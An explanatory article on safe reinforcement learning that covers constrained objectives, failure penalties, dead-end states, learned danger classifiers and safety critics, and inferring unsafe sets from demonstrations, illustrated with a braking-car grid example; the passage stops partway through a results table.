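# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning: models of unsafe states and learned safety critics

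## What has to be represented: failures, dead ends and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Errors are harmless in a simulated game, but on a physical machine they can cause damage and interrupt learning. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that tips over a carton of milk while learning to take it out of the fridge. The carton may break, and someone has to clean up and replace it before the robot can continue learning. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep such errors rare, both in the finished controller and, which is harder, while the agent is still learning. In both cases, the agent needs some representation of what it must not do.

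### States, actions and rewards

At each time step the agent observes the *state* s of its environment and picks an *action* a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a number, the *reward* r. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability to each possible action. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a *Markov decision process*, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower γ gives distant rewards less weight.

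Suppose a car drives along a line of cells that ends at a wall. At each step the agent raises the speed by 1, keeps it, or lowers it by 1 (never below 0), and the car then advances as many cells as its new speed. The state is the pair (speed, free cells ahead). Braking in (3,3) lowers the speed to 2 and moves the car forward two cells, so the next state is (2,1).

The *Q-function* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The Bellman equation expresses it through its own value one step later. With a reward of 1 for each cell covered, γ = 0.9 and a policy that always brakes, it reads:

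Q(s,a) = r + γ · E[Q(s′,a′)], so Q((3,3), brake) = 2 + 0.9 · Q((2,1), brake) = 2 + 0.9 · 1 = 2.9

Here a′ is the action the policy picks in s′, and E is the average over random outcomes. An agent can therefore improve its estimate after every step, without waiting for the run to end.

### A separate signal for safety

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a second number to each step, a cost c, and a budget d for the total:

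maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ_c^t c_t] ≤ d

The cost has its own discount factor, γ_c. Much of the work on learned safety models uses a yes-or-no label as the cost, 1 if the agent has failed and 0 otherwise, and ends the episode at the first failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose such labels because people can supply them more easily than graded costs. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that it is easy to see that a robot has fallen over or dropped an object, but hard to list in advance all the conditions that lead to a fall. Since the episode ends at the first failure, the costs sum to at most 1. If γ_c = 1, the expected sum is the probability of ever failing, and the budget is the risk the designer will accept.

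However, a budget on expected cost constrains safety only in the aggregate, as Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. Expected cost does not directly show whether the current state or action is pushing the system towards danger, and it gives the agent less to learn from as violations become rare. They compared four constrained methods on an emergency-braking task with 15 starting states. Three violated the physical stopping condition from at least one start, and the fourth stayed safe at a cost 39% above the optimum. Their own method, which learns a measure of long-run feasibility, stayed safe within about 1% of the optimum. The test is small and was run by the developers of the best-performing method, but the other methods' results are still disappointing for a task with only two state variables.

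### Why a large penalty is often not enough

Instead of imposing a constraint, one could subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the agent fails and train it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

In theory, penalizing failure can work. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, studied deterministic systems in which the agent must never fail and in which failure follows within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable. They proved that the penalty always has a finite threshold, and that with any penalty above it, however large, every optimal policy is safe and is the best of the safe policies. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods beat a well-known constrained algorithm.

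The size of the penalty is hard to choose. The sufficient penalty in the proof grows with 1/γ^T, where T is the longest possible time between the point of no return and the failure. For γ = 0.9 and T = 50 steps, that factor is about 194. Designers rarely know T, and according to *CSPO* (2026), very large penalties can make the learning gradients noisier and the resulting behaviour overly cautious.

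The proof also doesn't hold if the designer accepts some risk. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that has two actions, one that is safe and earns nothing and one that earns a reward and leads to failure. The risk budget in their example allows the second action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mix of the two actions scores the same, including always failing, so no penalty makes the 10% policy the only best one.

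Designers seem to set penalties for failure too low. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven of them ranked driving halfway and then crashing above leaving the car parked. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, by the paper's rough estimate, although one came from a racing game and need not meet that standard. If the penalty is raised to correct this, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that it should not move at all, and stop improving. Knox and colleagues think that a good starting policy or a gradually rising penalty could prevent this.

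Ending the episode at failure can also give the agent an incentive to fail. Suppose the agent receives a small negative reward at every step for the energy the car uses. Crashing then stops these penalties. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes this incentive in robot training and avoids it by making every reward term zero or positive.

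*FAITH* (2026) notes that a penalty makes safety and performance compete within the optimisation of one policy, so an update that makes the agent safer can undo progress on the task. The penalty coefficient also hides the designer's decision about how much harm to allow. *Position* (2025), which argues for using constraints across deep learning, observes that raising a permitted level of harm visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient has the same effect but can look like routine tuning.

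### Learning about failure without failing

An agent also learns nothing from a penalty until it has incurred it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the general problem, known as safe exploration, as how an agent can respect constraints during the initial learning period, when it cannot yet predict what its actions will do. Srinivasan and colleagues note the apparent contradiction that "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states". Failures can damage the machine and take time to reset, and they often provide little gradient information, as Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) remark in *A Learnable Safety Measure*. A robot that falls therefore gets little information about which direction to change its behaviour in.

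An agent may need fewer failures than one would expect to learn a useful safety constraint. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) start from a given policy that the constraint has to correct. They prove that the constraint only has to allow the best safe action and exclude the failing actions that are closer to the given policy than that action is. In a toy simulation of a hovering craft, the agent failed four times in 20 episodes, the last time in episode 15. Four crashes are acceptable in a toy simulation but would be too many for a car. The agent's estimate of the safe set was 43% too small, yet its actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the action range on average. When the given policy acted at random, the agent had to learn the whole safe set.

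The alternative is for the agent to learn from failures that happened elsewhere, such as in a simulator or in recorded earlier runs, but this doesn't prevent every failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) reports failures during learning even with the permitted risk set to 0, mainly because the neural network that estimates risk is still inaccurate early in training. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) traces most of the agent's remaining mistakes to regions of the state space where the safety policy had too little pre-training. So the failures the agent learns from have to cover the states it will later visit.

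### Failure set, dead ends and recoverable states

The agent should learn to avoid the *failure set*, which contains the states in which it has already failed. For the car, these are the states with a negative number of free cells. For example, braking in (2,0) leads to (1,−1), one cell into the wall. The agent has to look more than one step ahead to avoid this set, because the car may be going too fast to stop. A *dead end* is a state that is not yet a failure but from which every policy leads to one. All other states are *recoverable*, meaning that at least one policy avoids failure from there permanently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides the state space in this way but calls recoverable states "safe".

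In the car example the boundary follows from simple arithmetic. No policy stops the car in less space than braking at every step. From speed v, braking moves the car v−1 cells, then v−2, and so on down to 0, which adds up to

(v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v−1)/2 cells.

| Speed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free cells needed to stop | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

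The car can brake from (4,6) through (3,3), (2,1) and (1,0) to (0,0), where it stops at the wall undamaged. If it brakes from (4,5), it passes through (3,2) and (2,0) to (1,−1), which means it hits the wall. So (4,6) is recoverable, while (4,5) is a dead end even though the car has not yet crashed. With speeds from 0 to 5 and 0 to 15 free cells, 20 of the 96 states are dead ends.

Real braking follows nearly the same rule. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes an emergency-braking task in which the car can slow down by at most 10 metres per second squared. Stopping from speed v therefore takes at least v²/20 metres, or 20 metres from 20 metres per second. The paper tests a controller that plans ahead but checks for collisions only within a fixed number of steps. With a short horizon, the controller crashed from some states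 where it could still have avoided a crash, and with a longer horizon it crashed from fewer of them.

The failure set and the dead ends together form the *unrecoverable set*, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube of the failure set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes it as the states from which the system may be forced into failure even if it acts optimally. The recoverable states form the viability kernel, also called the maximum feasible region.

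Depending on its definition, a label may not account for dead ends, and a designer can easily miss this. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) marks an action as unsafe if it can lead to an unsafe state in the next step. That rule is sensible on the paper's grid worlds, where the hazards are obstacles such as holes in the ice. If it were applied to the braking car with the failure set as the unsafe states, it would mark none of the three actions in (4,5) as unsafe, because they move the car 3, 4 or 5 cells and none reaches the wall.

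A particular policy can also fail from a recoverable state. If a driver at (4,7) keeps the same speed for one step before braking, the car reaches (4,3) and then crashes, although braking immediately would have stopped it with one cell to spare. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish the region where a given policy stays safe from the largest region where some policy could. The first region typically starts small and grows during training.

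These boundaries are less sharp when outcomes are random. If the brakes sometimes fail on ice, there may be almost no moving state from which a policy is certain to avoid the wall, so it is more useful to estimate the probability of a crash.

### Two ways to represent danger

A *set model* classifies each state as inside or outside the unsafe set. For the car, a state is unsafe if there are fewer than v(v−1)/2 free cells. A robot that sees the world through a camera has no such formula and needs a learned classifier instead. To judge an action, a set model needs a prediction of the next state. In (4,10), keeping the speed leads to (4,6), which is safe, and accelerating leads to (5,5), which is unsafe. The model doesn't measure degrees of safety, so it treats (4,6) and (4,60) as equally safe, though a single step without braking from (4,6) puts the car in the unsafe set.

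A *safety critic* scores a state, or a state and an action together, by the failure expected later. A *risk critic* estimates the discounted probability of future failure, and a *worst-case critic* estimates the worst constraint violation on the path ahead. A critic that takes the action as an input can score "accelerate in (4,10)" directly, without predicting the next state. The designer sets a *risk threshold*, ε, above which the agent refuses an action. As with any Q-function, the score depends on the policy assumed for the steps that follow. State (4,7) counts as a certain crash under the policy of the driver who brakes one step late, but carries no risk under prompt braking.

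## Training a classifier of unsafe states from labelled failures

The simplest set model is a *classifier*, a function that learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. The examples are states the agent has visited, labelled 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The classifier is a neural network that takes in a state, or a compressed version of a camera image, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training brings these outputs as close to the labels as possible.

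A sensor can often label the failure set, as a car's impact sensor does for crashes, but it can't detect dead ends. The designer therefore has to decide how to label the states that came before a failure.

### Intrinsic Fear

*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposed labelling a fixed number of states before each failure as dangerous. Its method, Intrinsic Fear, addresses a weakness of deep Q-networks (DQNs), agents that estimate the Q-function with a neural network and usually take the action with the highest estimate.

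A DQN can forget how to avoid a failure. After it learns to avoid one, it rarely visits the nearby states, so they make up a shrinking share of its training data. Further updates can then change the network's estimates for these states until the agent tries the fatal action again. An agent that stores a separate value for every state doesn't have this problem, but such a table is impractical when there are very many states.

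Lipton and colleagues built a small task to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves about 0.01 left or right at each step, and earns a reward equal to the position. Going past either end is fatal. The best policy is to climb until close to the top and then turn back. The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal version of this policy, but as training continued it alternated between that policy and one that always moved right. Its failure rate settled at a constant level despite further training.

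Intrinsic Fear trains a classifier, the danger model, alongside the DQN:

1. When the agent fails, the program adds the last k states before the failure to a list of danger states, and the earlier states of that episode to a list of safe states. The number k is the *fear radius*.
2. After every step, the program trains the danger model on a small batch, half of it from the danger list with label 1 and half from the safe list with label 0.
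3. When the program updates the Q-function, it subtracts a penalty in proportion to the danger model's output d for the next state:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − λ · d(s′)

Here y is the target towards which the program moves Q(s,a), the maximum is over the next action a′, and λ is the *fear factor*. Suppose λ = 10 and the danger model gives (4,2) a score of 0.9. A car that holds its speed in (4,6) receives a reward of 4 for the cells it covers but a penalty of 9 for arriving in (4,2). The agent is therefore penalized for approaching a crash as well as for crashing. The program raises λ gradually from zero, which limits the influence of the danger model while it is still untrained.

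The equal halves in step 2 keep old failures in the training data however rare they become, but they also mean that the danger model's output is not a probability of failure. Suppose the lists hold 1,000 danger states and 99,000 safe ones, and one state appears 10 times in the first list and 990 times in the second. Failure followed within k steps on 1% of visits to that state, yet a perfectly trained danger model scores it 0.5, because it makes up 1% of each list.

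### Lost reward and measured results

The penalty changes the objective, so the agent may give up some reward to stay away from danger. Lipton and colleagues bound this loss. If the best policy for the original task is in the danger zone for at most a fraction p of the time, its average penalty is at most λp per step. The policy that is best under the penalty must do at least as well after penalties are subtracted, so it loses at most λp of reward per step. On the hill, where they set λ to 40 and the reward is at most 1 per step, a p of 1% allows a loss of 0.4 per step. The bound is therefore useful only if good policies almost never come near a failure, which the method assumes. It also does not limit the number of failures.

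A second bound allows for errors in the danger model, but it is very loose. It contains the term 3200 · (VC + log 1/δ)/N, which is meant to limit the share of states that the model misclassifies. Here VC measures the complexity of the classifier, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and N is the number of training examples. For a complexity of 1,000, the term stays above 1, and so provides no information, until N passes 3.2 million.

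The experiments are more encouraging. On the hill, with a fear radius of 5, every agent with Intrinsic Fear stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. Some agents with Intrinsic Fear failed only a few hundred times in millions of steps. Replaying stored failures more often, a simpler remedy for forgetting, did not improve on the DQN.

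Lipton and colleagues also tested Intrinsic Fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a failure. It earned more reward than the DQN in all three. In Freeway, the DQN earned no reward in a few thousand episodes. In Seaquest, the Intrinsic Fear agent scored more points than the DQN but lost lives about as often.

### How far back to label

The fear radius is hard to choose even for the braking car. A driver who holds a speed of 4 passes through (4,10), (4,6) and (4,2) and then crashes. The car needs 6 free cells to stop from that speed, so the first two states are recoverable and the third is a dead end. A radius of 3 marks all three as dangerous. A radius of 1 marks only (4,2), where a warning comes too late to act on. That label can still help at (4,6), because the Q-learning penalty lowers the value of the action that leads to (4,2).

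A radius of 1 produces wrong labels at a higher speed. A driver who holds a speed of 6 passes through (6,20), (6,14), (6,8) and (6,2) before crashing. Stopping takes 15 cells, so the last three states are dead ends, and a radius of 1 labels two of them safe. A radius of 3 labels all four states correctly, although it was too wide at speed 4. No single radius fits both drivers, because the number of dead ends before a crash grows with speed.

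Lipton and colleagues ran into this problem on Cart-Pole. They first used a shorter radius, and in the unsuccessful runs the danger model's output rose above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a failure, when the agent could no longer avoid it. In the successful runs, the model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which may have given the agent a more gradual signal to learn from. They then widened the radius to 20.

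Intrinsic Fear also has no unsafe states to label until the agent has failed. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained a fear model in advance on 38 short sequences that approach a danger and 38 that do not. The agent sees a simulated pavement through a camera and has to reach a goal without stepping into the road, which ends the episode without any penalty. The agent receives a negative reward when its last few images resemble the dangerous sequences closely enough.

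Episodes in this task, which last at most 150 steps, averaged 115 steps without the fear response, 129 with a low threshold for it, 135 with a medium one and 108 with a high one. Average task reward never exceeded 0.001, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that had an optimal policy to copy. The agents that lived longer had therefore learned to stay out of the road but hardly ever reached the goal. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the low reward partly to the learning algorithm's poor exploration. A version that judged single images did worse, with episodes of 61 steps. Its fear response never switched off completely, and the constant small penalty made it worthwhile for the agent to end the episode by dying.

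### Labelling actions by trying to recover

In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) label pairs of a state and an action instead of states alone. They call a pair a *negative demonstration* if the action leads to a failure or a dead end, and a positive one if it leads to a recoverable state. Under these definitions, holding speed is positive at (4,10) and negative at (4,6), although the same driver did both on the way to the same crash.

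In a simple maze, Pham and colleagues could produce such labels by rule. A person steered the agent through 500 runs with a mouse, which gave 7,228 positive pairs. For the negatives, they sampled other moves from the same states and kept those that hit an obstacle or the border. They also added the person's moves in reverse, assuming that going back is wrong. Together these gave 15,994 negative pairs, some of which were unhelpful rather than dangerous.

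Such a rule no longer works when an action's effects appear only many steps later. Pham and colleagues then train a second policy solely for survival and start it from states whose status is uncertain. If it survives for a set number of steps, the program labels the pair that led to the starting state as positive, along with all earlier pairs in the run. If it fails in several attempts, the program labels that pair and all later ones as negative. The program uses binary search, starting in the middle of the run, so each test labels about half of the remaining pairs.

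For the driver at speed 4, the survival policy would brake successfully from (4,6) and fail from (4,2), which puts the boundary in the right place without a fear radius. But the policy must already be trained to brake, because a poorly trained one also crashes from (4,6), and the program then records a recoverable state as unrecoverable. The program must also be able to reset the environment to any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator and usually hard on a real machine.

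A neural network learns from these pairs a set of linear inequalities that limit the action in each state. If the task policy proposes an action that violates them, the program executes the closest action that satisfies them. Pham and colleagues tested this on moving to a target among randomly placed obstacles. They found it most useful when only the constraint network could observe the obstacles. They compared rewards, not numbers of collisions, so the test does not show how many failures the constraints prevented.

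### Predicting the number of steps to failure

Another way to avoid choosing a fear radius is to predict how far away the failure is. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai et al., 2025) labels every state with the number of actions the agent took from there to reach an unsafe state. In the crash at speed 4, the labels are 3, 2 and 1. If a run contains no failure, every state in it gets the maximum label, called the safety horizon.

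The steps-to-cost model outputs a probability for each distance. If one driver in four crashes three steps after (4,10) and the others stop safely, the model should assign a probability of 25% to three steps and 75% to the horizon. A single danger score could not distinguish this state from one where a crash is certain but further away.

Mani and colleagues add the model's output to the agent's observation instead of subtracting a penalty, and let the agent learn how to use it. They motivate this with an island environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the agent has to reach a goal without entering the water. After some early penalties, an ordinary DQN gave low values to all states and moved back and forth between two or three cells. An agent that also received its distance to the nearest water learned to reach the goal.

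In the main experiments, the model learned these distances during training from the agent's own runs. The table shows two existing constrained algorithms, CPO and CRPO, with and without the model. In one task, a simulated hand turns a pen without dropping it, and in the other, a car drives through traffic.

| Method | Pen drops in training | Driving success at the end | Collision cost in training |
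|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 | 9% | 2,715 |
| CPO with steps-to-cost | 4,797 | 47% | 1,997 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 22% | 2,966 |
| CRPO with steps-to-cost | 4,626 | 53% | 2,889 |

The model reduced pen drops by 28% for CPO and 20% for CRPO. For CRPO, it improved driving much more than it reduced collisions. The driving results varied widely across the five training runs. The hand still dropped the pen thousands of times, so the method would still need a safer way to start on a real hand.

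In a separate comparison, training the model on runs from many past policies helped more than training it only on the current policy's runs. A single estimate of the current policy's failure probability did not help, probably because CPO already learns one.

The safety horizon has part of the same problem as the fear radius. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that leads to an unsafe state. Failure is already unavoidable from the first state on the track, but the model rates that state as safe because the failure is many steps away. They consider such cases atypical of physical robots.

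### Labels from people

Sensors do not detect every failure. An aggressive lane change may cause no collision, but a passenger would still call it unsafe. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch the agent and intervene before harmful actions, which provided labels without requiring the failures to happen. They then trained a classifier to imitate the interventions, so that the person did not have to watch indefinitely, and tested it on Atari games.

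Judging every step is slow, so Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask for one label per stretch of a run. The evaluator marks a stretch as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. Learning from these labels exactly requires multiplying the safety probabilities of all the states in the stretch, but this product becomes tiny when the stretch is long (about 0.00004 for 1,000 states at 0.99 each). Chirra and colleagues therefore give each state the label of its whole stretch and train an ordinary classifier, which learns to classify a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones.

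If the labels are correct and cover all states, this rule never classifies an unsafe state as safe, but it can classify safe states as unsafe if they often appear alongside unsafe ones. Chirra and colleagues treat this as a bias towards caution. Some of this bias is useful for an agent that has to look ahead. If each stretch is a complete run, a dead end such as (4,2) appears only in runs that crash, so the classifier marks it as unsafe even though nobody labelled it. The classifier marks a recoverable state such as (4,10) as unsafe only if most of the drivers who pass through it crash.

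In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, the agent earned at least about 80% of the reward of the best run of an algorithm that knew the true costs. To save labels, the program showed the evaluator only runs with enough unfamiliar states, and in one comparison it made about 1,950 queries. But the evaluator in all these experiments was a script with access to the true costs. A person could mistakenly mark an unsafe stretch as safe, which would remove the guarantee. The tasks with small obstacles and the driving tasks needed a label for every step. In the driving tasks, this was because an untrained agent was so unsafe that every longer stretch would have been marked unsafe.

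### What a state classifier leaves open

A classifier of states gives each state one score, whatever the agent does next. A high score for (4,6) does not show that the car can still stop, or that only braking will stop it. In Intrinsic Fear, the Q-function has to learn this by trying the actions. Lipton and colleagues expect that their method might fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state. All states are then equally close to failure, so the classifier has no difference between them to learn.

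Pham and colleagues use constraints that supply a replacement action, but only the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed. They designed the network to always permit some actions, because the program could not otherwise compute a replacement. The network therefore permits actions even in a dead end, where none is safe. The survival policy that sorts the training examples learns which action to take, but its label records only whether it survived.

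## Inferring the unsafe set when no state has been labelled

For many constraints, nobody has labelled any states, but there are records of behaviour. Some come from experts who respected the constraint, and others are whole trajectories that someone has marked as bad without saying which step was unsafe. Both kinds of record give only partial information about the unsafe set.

### Routes the expert did not take

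Suppose an observer who can't see the wall watches a driver in (4,10) who earns 1 for each cell covered. The driver holds the speed to (4,6) and then brakes to a stop, covering 10 cells in all. Holding the speed for two more steps would have taken the car through (4,2) and (4,−2) and covered 12 cells in less time. The driver passed up the extra reward, so at least one state on that route must be forbidden. The driver visited (4,6), so the forbidden state must be (4,2), (4,−2) or both.

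Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The designer must know what the expert is minimising, such as path length, and also how the system moves and where each task starts and ends. The algorithm has three steps:

1. For each demonstration, the program generates trajectories that reach the same goal at a lower cost. It starts from one such trajectory, changes it by a random amount in a random direction while keeping the cost below the expert's, and repeats.
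2. It divides the space into cells and gives each cell a variable, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe.
3. An integer program, an optimisation over whole-number variables, looks for values that put only 0s on every demonstration and at least one 1 on every cheaper trajectory.

A long lower-cost trajectory provides little information, because any of its new cells could be the unsafe one. So the program also varies short pieces of a demonstration and leaves the rest fixed. If a lower-cost variation changes only one point, that point must be unsafe.

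Chou and colleagues illustrate the method on a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, where the expert takes the shortest permitted path. Before any demonstration, there are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. The table shows how many remain.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the demonstrations alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using cheaper routes as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

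More demonstrations would not reduce the last three candidates to one. The candidates differ only over two cells, with the first, the second or both marked unsafe, and no path with a higher reward passes through just one of those cells.

The method also cannot learn the interior of a forbidden region. Chou and colleagues prove that it can only be certain about unsafe states within one step's length of the region's edge. A path that goes deeper must first cross this outer layer, and that crossing is enough to explain why the expert avoided the path. An agent that stays outside doesn't need to know the interior, but the outer layer can have gaps too. Along a long straight edge, for instance, no shortcut enters the region at only one point. The set of states that the method could prove unsafe was therefore much smaller than the true one. Assuming that unsafe cells cluster together filled many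 of the gaps but removed the guarantee.

People also don't take optimal routes, so a route with a slightly lower cost than the one they took may be safe. With human demonstrations from a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was at least 10% lower than the demonstration's, and gave routes closer in cost a lower probability of being unsafe. The error was higher than in any of their other experiments.

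The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) therefore replaces the cells with simple shapes, such as boxes, and infers their positions and sizes, which makes the method usable for a robot arm with seven joints. To classify a state, the program checks whether the data are consistent with the state being safe and whether they are consistent with it being unsafe. If only one is possible, the classification is certain. Otherwise, the state is left undetermined. This guarantee holds only if there are enough boxes to describe the true unsafe set, and the number needed can't be determined from the demonstrations, because an obstacle that none of them had to avoid doesn't affect them.

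### Constraint learning as a game

*Inverse constraint learning* finds the expert's rejected options by reinforcement learning instead of random sampling. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, analyse a version that Kim and colleagues published in 2023, which treats the problem as a game between two players. The policy player looks for the policy π with the highest reward that the current constraint allows. The constraint player then looks for a cost function c that is high where the policy player goes and low where the expert goes:

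- policy player: maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ
- constraint player: maximise J(π, c) − J(π_expert, c)

Here J(π, r) is the expected total reward under π, J(π, c) is the expected total cost, and δ is a small tolerance. If several tasks share the same constraint, the constraint player averages over the tasks and over the policies from earlier rounds.

In a simulator where the wall does not stop the car, an unconstrained learner accelerates from (4,10) through (5,5) to (6,−1). The expert visits neither the dead end (5,5) nor (6,−1), so the constraint player marks both as unsafe. The learner then holds its speed to reach (4,6) and accelerates to (5,1), and the constraint player marks (5,1) as well. This continues until the learner drives like the expert.

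### Why the inferred set contains dead ends

Qadri and colleagues show that inverse constraint learning infers the unrecoverable set, which includes both the failure set and the dead ends, the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. Most work on the method had assumed that it infers the failure set alone.

The lemma compares two experts who maximise the same objective, but one must avoid the failure set and the other must avoid the whole unrecoverable set, which contains the failure set. An expert who never fails can't have entered the unrecoverable set, because failure would have followed. An expert who avoids the unrecoverable set also avoids the failure set. The two problems therefore have the same solutions, and safe demonstrations can't show which rule the expert followed. This argument holds only if entering the unrecoverable set makes failure certain, so it assumes that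 disturbances such as wind are either absent or as unfavourable as possible.

The theorem shows which set the game produces. If the constraint player is a perfectly trained classifier, its output for a state s is

c(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where ρ is how often each of them visits s. Both policies include some randomness, because their objective rewards varied actions. The unconstrained learner therefore visits every state sometimes. The expert sometimes visits every recoverable state but never an unrecoverable one. The ratio is then infinite on the unrecoverable set and finite everywhere else, so a single round is enough to recover the set.

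This proof depends mainly on the assumption that the expert visits every recoverable state. Under that assumption, the unrecoverable states are those that never appear in the demonstrations, and one could list them without knowing the reward. Real demonstrations are finite, so they omit some recoverable states, and the classifier marks these as unsafe too if the learner visits them. Using many tasks helps because only the combined demonstrations have to cover the recoverable states.

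Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that steers around a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations between different start and goal positions. One version of the car could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and the other by only 0.7. They computed the true unrecoverable sets numerically on a grid of 8 million states. The inferred sets resembled the true ones for both cars, and the set was larger for the less agile car. They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations, but could not easily add more because every task requires training a full policy in each round. The experiment also suggests that the difference had gone unnoticed because earlier studies often used agile systems, which can turn away at the last moment and so have almost no states from which a later failure is unavoidable.

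Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, build on this result. They use the inferred set to label simulated states, then train a safety filter on those labels. In four simulated tasks, the filter performed about as well as one trained on the true labels. The conditions were favourable, since the experts followed a known controller and deviated from it only for safety. Yang and Sibai note that if an expert deviates for other reasons, the method also labels as unsafe the safe states that the expert skipped. For example, a driver who slows down early for comfort would make the inferred set too large.

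### What happens when the brakes change

The location of a wall is the same for every car, but the dead ends in front of it depend on the brakes. Suppose the expert's car can lower its speed by 2 per step, instead of the usual 1. It then needs much less space to stop:

| Speed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free cells needed, strong brakes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
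| Free cells needed, weak brakes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

If a safety filter for the weak-braked car uses the unsafe set inferred from the strong-braked car, it lets the car hold its speed in (4,7). The next state is (4,3), which has 3 free cells. Strong brakes need only 2 to stop the car, but weak brakes need 6, so the car crashes whatever it does next.

The designer can avoid this by using the inferred set as a new failure set and training the weak-braked car to stay out of it permanently. The car then has to learn its own dead ends, and it ends up needing 6 free cells at speed 4, as it should. Qadri and colleagues warn that such a transfer makes a car too cautious if the expert's car was only moderately agile, but this does not follow from their assumption that the less agile car's unrecoverable set contains the other car's. A car that stays out of the larger set is also outside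 the smaller one, so forbidding the smaller set as well does not restrict it further.

Transfer in the opposite direction does cause conservatism. A strong-braked car that has to avoid the weak-braked car's set must stay out of (4,2), (4,3), (4,4) and (4,5), although it could stop from all of them. Qadri and colleagues suggest inferring a set from each of several systems and keeping only the states that all the sets share. This would approximate the failure set if at least one of the systems is very agile. With the two cars above, the result would still include (4,1), which is not a crash.

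### Learning from demonstrations without inferring a set

An agent can also learn from safe demonstrations without an explicit constraint. SafeQIL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) present in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, builds the agent's caution directly into the Q-function. A classifier estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations and not from the agent's own runs. The agent then in effect learns from a mixture of the task reward r and a penalty for unfamiliarity:

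R = φ(s) · r + (1 − φ(s)) · log φ(s)

For a task reward of 4, the mixture is about 3.6 in a state with φ = 0.9 and about −1.7 in a state with φ = 0.1. In unfamiliar states, the program also finds the most similar demonstrated state and penalizes any Q-value above that state's value. This discourages the agent from valuing unfamiliar states more highly than behaviour known to be safe. Because the agent receives this signal at every step, it can learn to return to familiar states after leaving them. By contrast, methods that score a whole trajectory can reject all of it because of one unfamiliar step.

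Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, none of which violated the safety constraint. The table compares SafeQIL with SAC, a standard algorithm that ignores the constraint, and with VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints. Each entry gives the reward and then the safety cost.

| Task | SAC | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
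|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
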